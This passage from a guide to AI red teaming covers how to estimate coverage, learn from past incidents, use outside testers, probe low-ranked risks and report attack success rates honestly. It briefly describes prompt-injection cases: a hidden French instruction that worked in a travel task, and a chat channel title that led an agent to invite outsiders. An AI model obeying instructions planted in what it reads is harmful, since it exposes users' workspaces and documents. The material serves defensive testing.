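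A single team can use a related method from software testing. *STADS* (2018) treats each new kind of program behaviour as a species and estimates the chance that the next test will discover another. The estimate is the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the number of tests. If an automated attacker makes 2,000 attempts on the example assistant and six gaps turn up just once each, the next attempt has about a 0.3% chance of revealing a new one. That is a good reason to stop running that attacker but not to stop testing, because the estimate applies only to what this attacker can find. A tool that repeats itself will quickly produce a very low estimate.

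None of these calculations covers anything outside the scope.

### Learning from attacks that someone else found

The team can compare its old scopes with what happened afterwards. For each incident at the firm, and each published attack on a similar system, someone checks the scope in force at the time to find out why the tests didn't prevent it.

| What the old documents show | Probable cause | What to change |
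|---|---|---|
| The entry point isn't on the map | Nobody knew about the connection | Check real connections instead of diagrams |
| It is on the map, but the scope left it out | The ranking was wrong, or the firm couldn't get permission | The estimate behind the ranking, or the supplier contract |
| The team tested it and found nothing | Too few tries, or unsuitable methods | Tools, time or testers |
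| The team found it, but it was still open | Nobody made the repair | Deadlines and responsibility for repairs |

The forgotten Langflow machine in the earlier example belongs in the top row. The Binance theft would belong in the second row for a firm whose tests imitated only strangers sending email, since the attacker used an internal AI tool from an employee's computer. Someone who didn't write the scope should do the sorting, because its author will be tempted to decide that a vague phrase covered the attack. The check also makes the scope look more complete than it is, because it includes only attacks that people noticed, and hidden instructions leave little trace.

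A firm can treat reports from outsiders as a second team's findings. If outsiders report eight real flaws in a year and the red team already knew of two of them, the team is probably finding about a quarter of what outsiders can find. The firm needs a published address for reports and, as Mozilla requires, a way to reproduce each flaw.

Public exercises bring in many outsiders at once. Kennedy and colleagues describe three from late 2024:

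- NIST's pilot exercise enrolled 457 US residents, who attacked three language models online. They tried to make a meal planner give harmful advice, a travel adviser make mistakes, and a film guide reveal spoilers.
- At a security conference that October, testers chosen from the 30 highest scorers in that pilot attacked office software from four companies.
- An exercise with Singapore's media regulator looked for cultural bias in nine countries and languages.

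Kennedy and colleagues don't compare the findings with those of an in-house team on the same systems, so the exercises don't show how much more outsiders notice. A mixed group probably helps most with language. Majumdar and colleagues say that most testing is still limited to English. In Damianakis and Psounis's experiments, a hidden instruction written entirely in French worked in a travel task, although none of the three rival tools had succeeded by switching language. If the example firm has French suppliers, it should have a French speaker on the team. It can't invite the public to attack its real documents, but it could offer a copy of the system with invented ones.

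### Testing what ranked low

A team that tests only the top of its ranking will never discover that it ranked something too low. It should set aside part of its time, perhaps a tenth, for entries it would otherwise skip, and choose them at random rather than by habit. In the example scope, that is two of the 20 tester-days. If ten low-ranked entries each need one day and the firm tests twice a year, the team will get through all of them in two and a half years.

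The first excluded risk to test might be a dishonest developer. The scope left this out because a second person approves each change to the firm's system prompt. With the manager's permission, a developer could submit a harmful change to the test copy and see whether the second person notices. This takes an hour or two and tests the safeguard the firm relied on to exclude the risk.

Google's system found more than three times as many distinct flaws when it explored untested ground as when it refined what it already had. That supports spending these days on exploration, even though the team will find nothing on some of them and a manager may object that the time would be better spent on hidden instructions. One of the surprises was an instruction in the title of a chat channel, which few teams would have listed as an entry point. The channel contained no messages, but the agent read the title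 and invited outsiders to the workspace.

### Does red teaming only reassure?

Some critics think red teaming often makes an organisation look careful without making its system much safer. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, ask in their subtitle whether it is a "silver bullet or security theater". They point out that an internal team may never recommend blocking a release, because its employer wants the release to go ahead. An external team is more likely to recommend blocking it but often can't enforce the recommendation. Majumdar and colleagues add that the exercise is only for show unless someone tracks the findings, fixes the flaws and checks that the fixes haven't caused new problems.

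These criticisms concern what organisations do with the results, and organisations can answer them. Before the test begins, the example firm can decide which findings would rule out using the assistant and who has the authority to block its use. If no possible result would change the firm's plans, the criticisms apply to that test.

The other main complaint is that red teams concentrate on the model, and the bank chatbot and the Hugging Face intrusion both support it. Majumdar and colleagues want red teams to examine all seven stages of a system's life: inception, design, data, development, deployment, maintenance and retirement. The objection to this wider programme is that it takes more resources. A manager can question the need for an assistant in a meeting, but few people can break into a test machine. Majumdar and colleagues also call red teaming only a small part of a more complete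 set of tools.

No amount of red teaming can prove that a system is safe, but one successful attack can prove that it is unsafe. If a single marked contract reaches the wrong mailbox, the red team has found a real flaw, no matter how many other attempts failed, and the firm can then close that route.

### What a report can honestly claim

An attack success rate means little unless the test conditions are known. *Comparison requires valid measurement* treats the rate as an estimate that depends on what counts as success, which goals the attacker pursues, and what the attacker knows and may do. It likens careless comparison of these rates to a medical trial that compares two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one. A red team makes the same mistake if it allows ten tries per attack one year and one try the next, then reports that the assistant has improved. The two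 tests also need the same judge, because language models used as judges can misgrade replies.

The figures below are invented to show the difference between a tempting claim and one that the evidence supports.

| Tempting claim | Claim the team can defend |
|---|---|
| "The assistant is secure against prompt injection" | "With all safeguards on, no marked contract reached an unapproved mailbox in 500 attempts on each of four routes, by an attacker that adapted" |
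| "We tested it with 2,000 attacks" | "The 2,000 attempts used 14 techniques and exposed three separate gaps" |
| "The success rate has halved since last year" | The same words, if both tests used the same goals, attacker, number of tries and definition of success |
| "We found no serious problems" | "We found none in the parts listed here, and we did not test the real tool server, the live assistant or the provider's machines" |

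Feffer, Sinha and colleagues recommend that reports identify the important risks a team knowingly left untested. Those exclusions belong on the first page, next to the findings, because a manager who reads only that page will otherwise assume the team tested everything. The page should also give the date and the model version, since the provider may have replaced the model by the time anyone reads the report.
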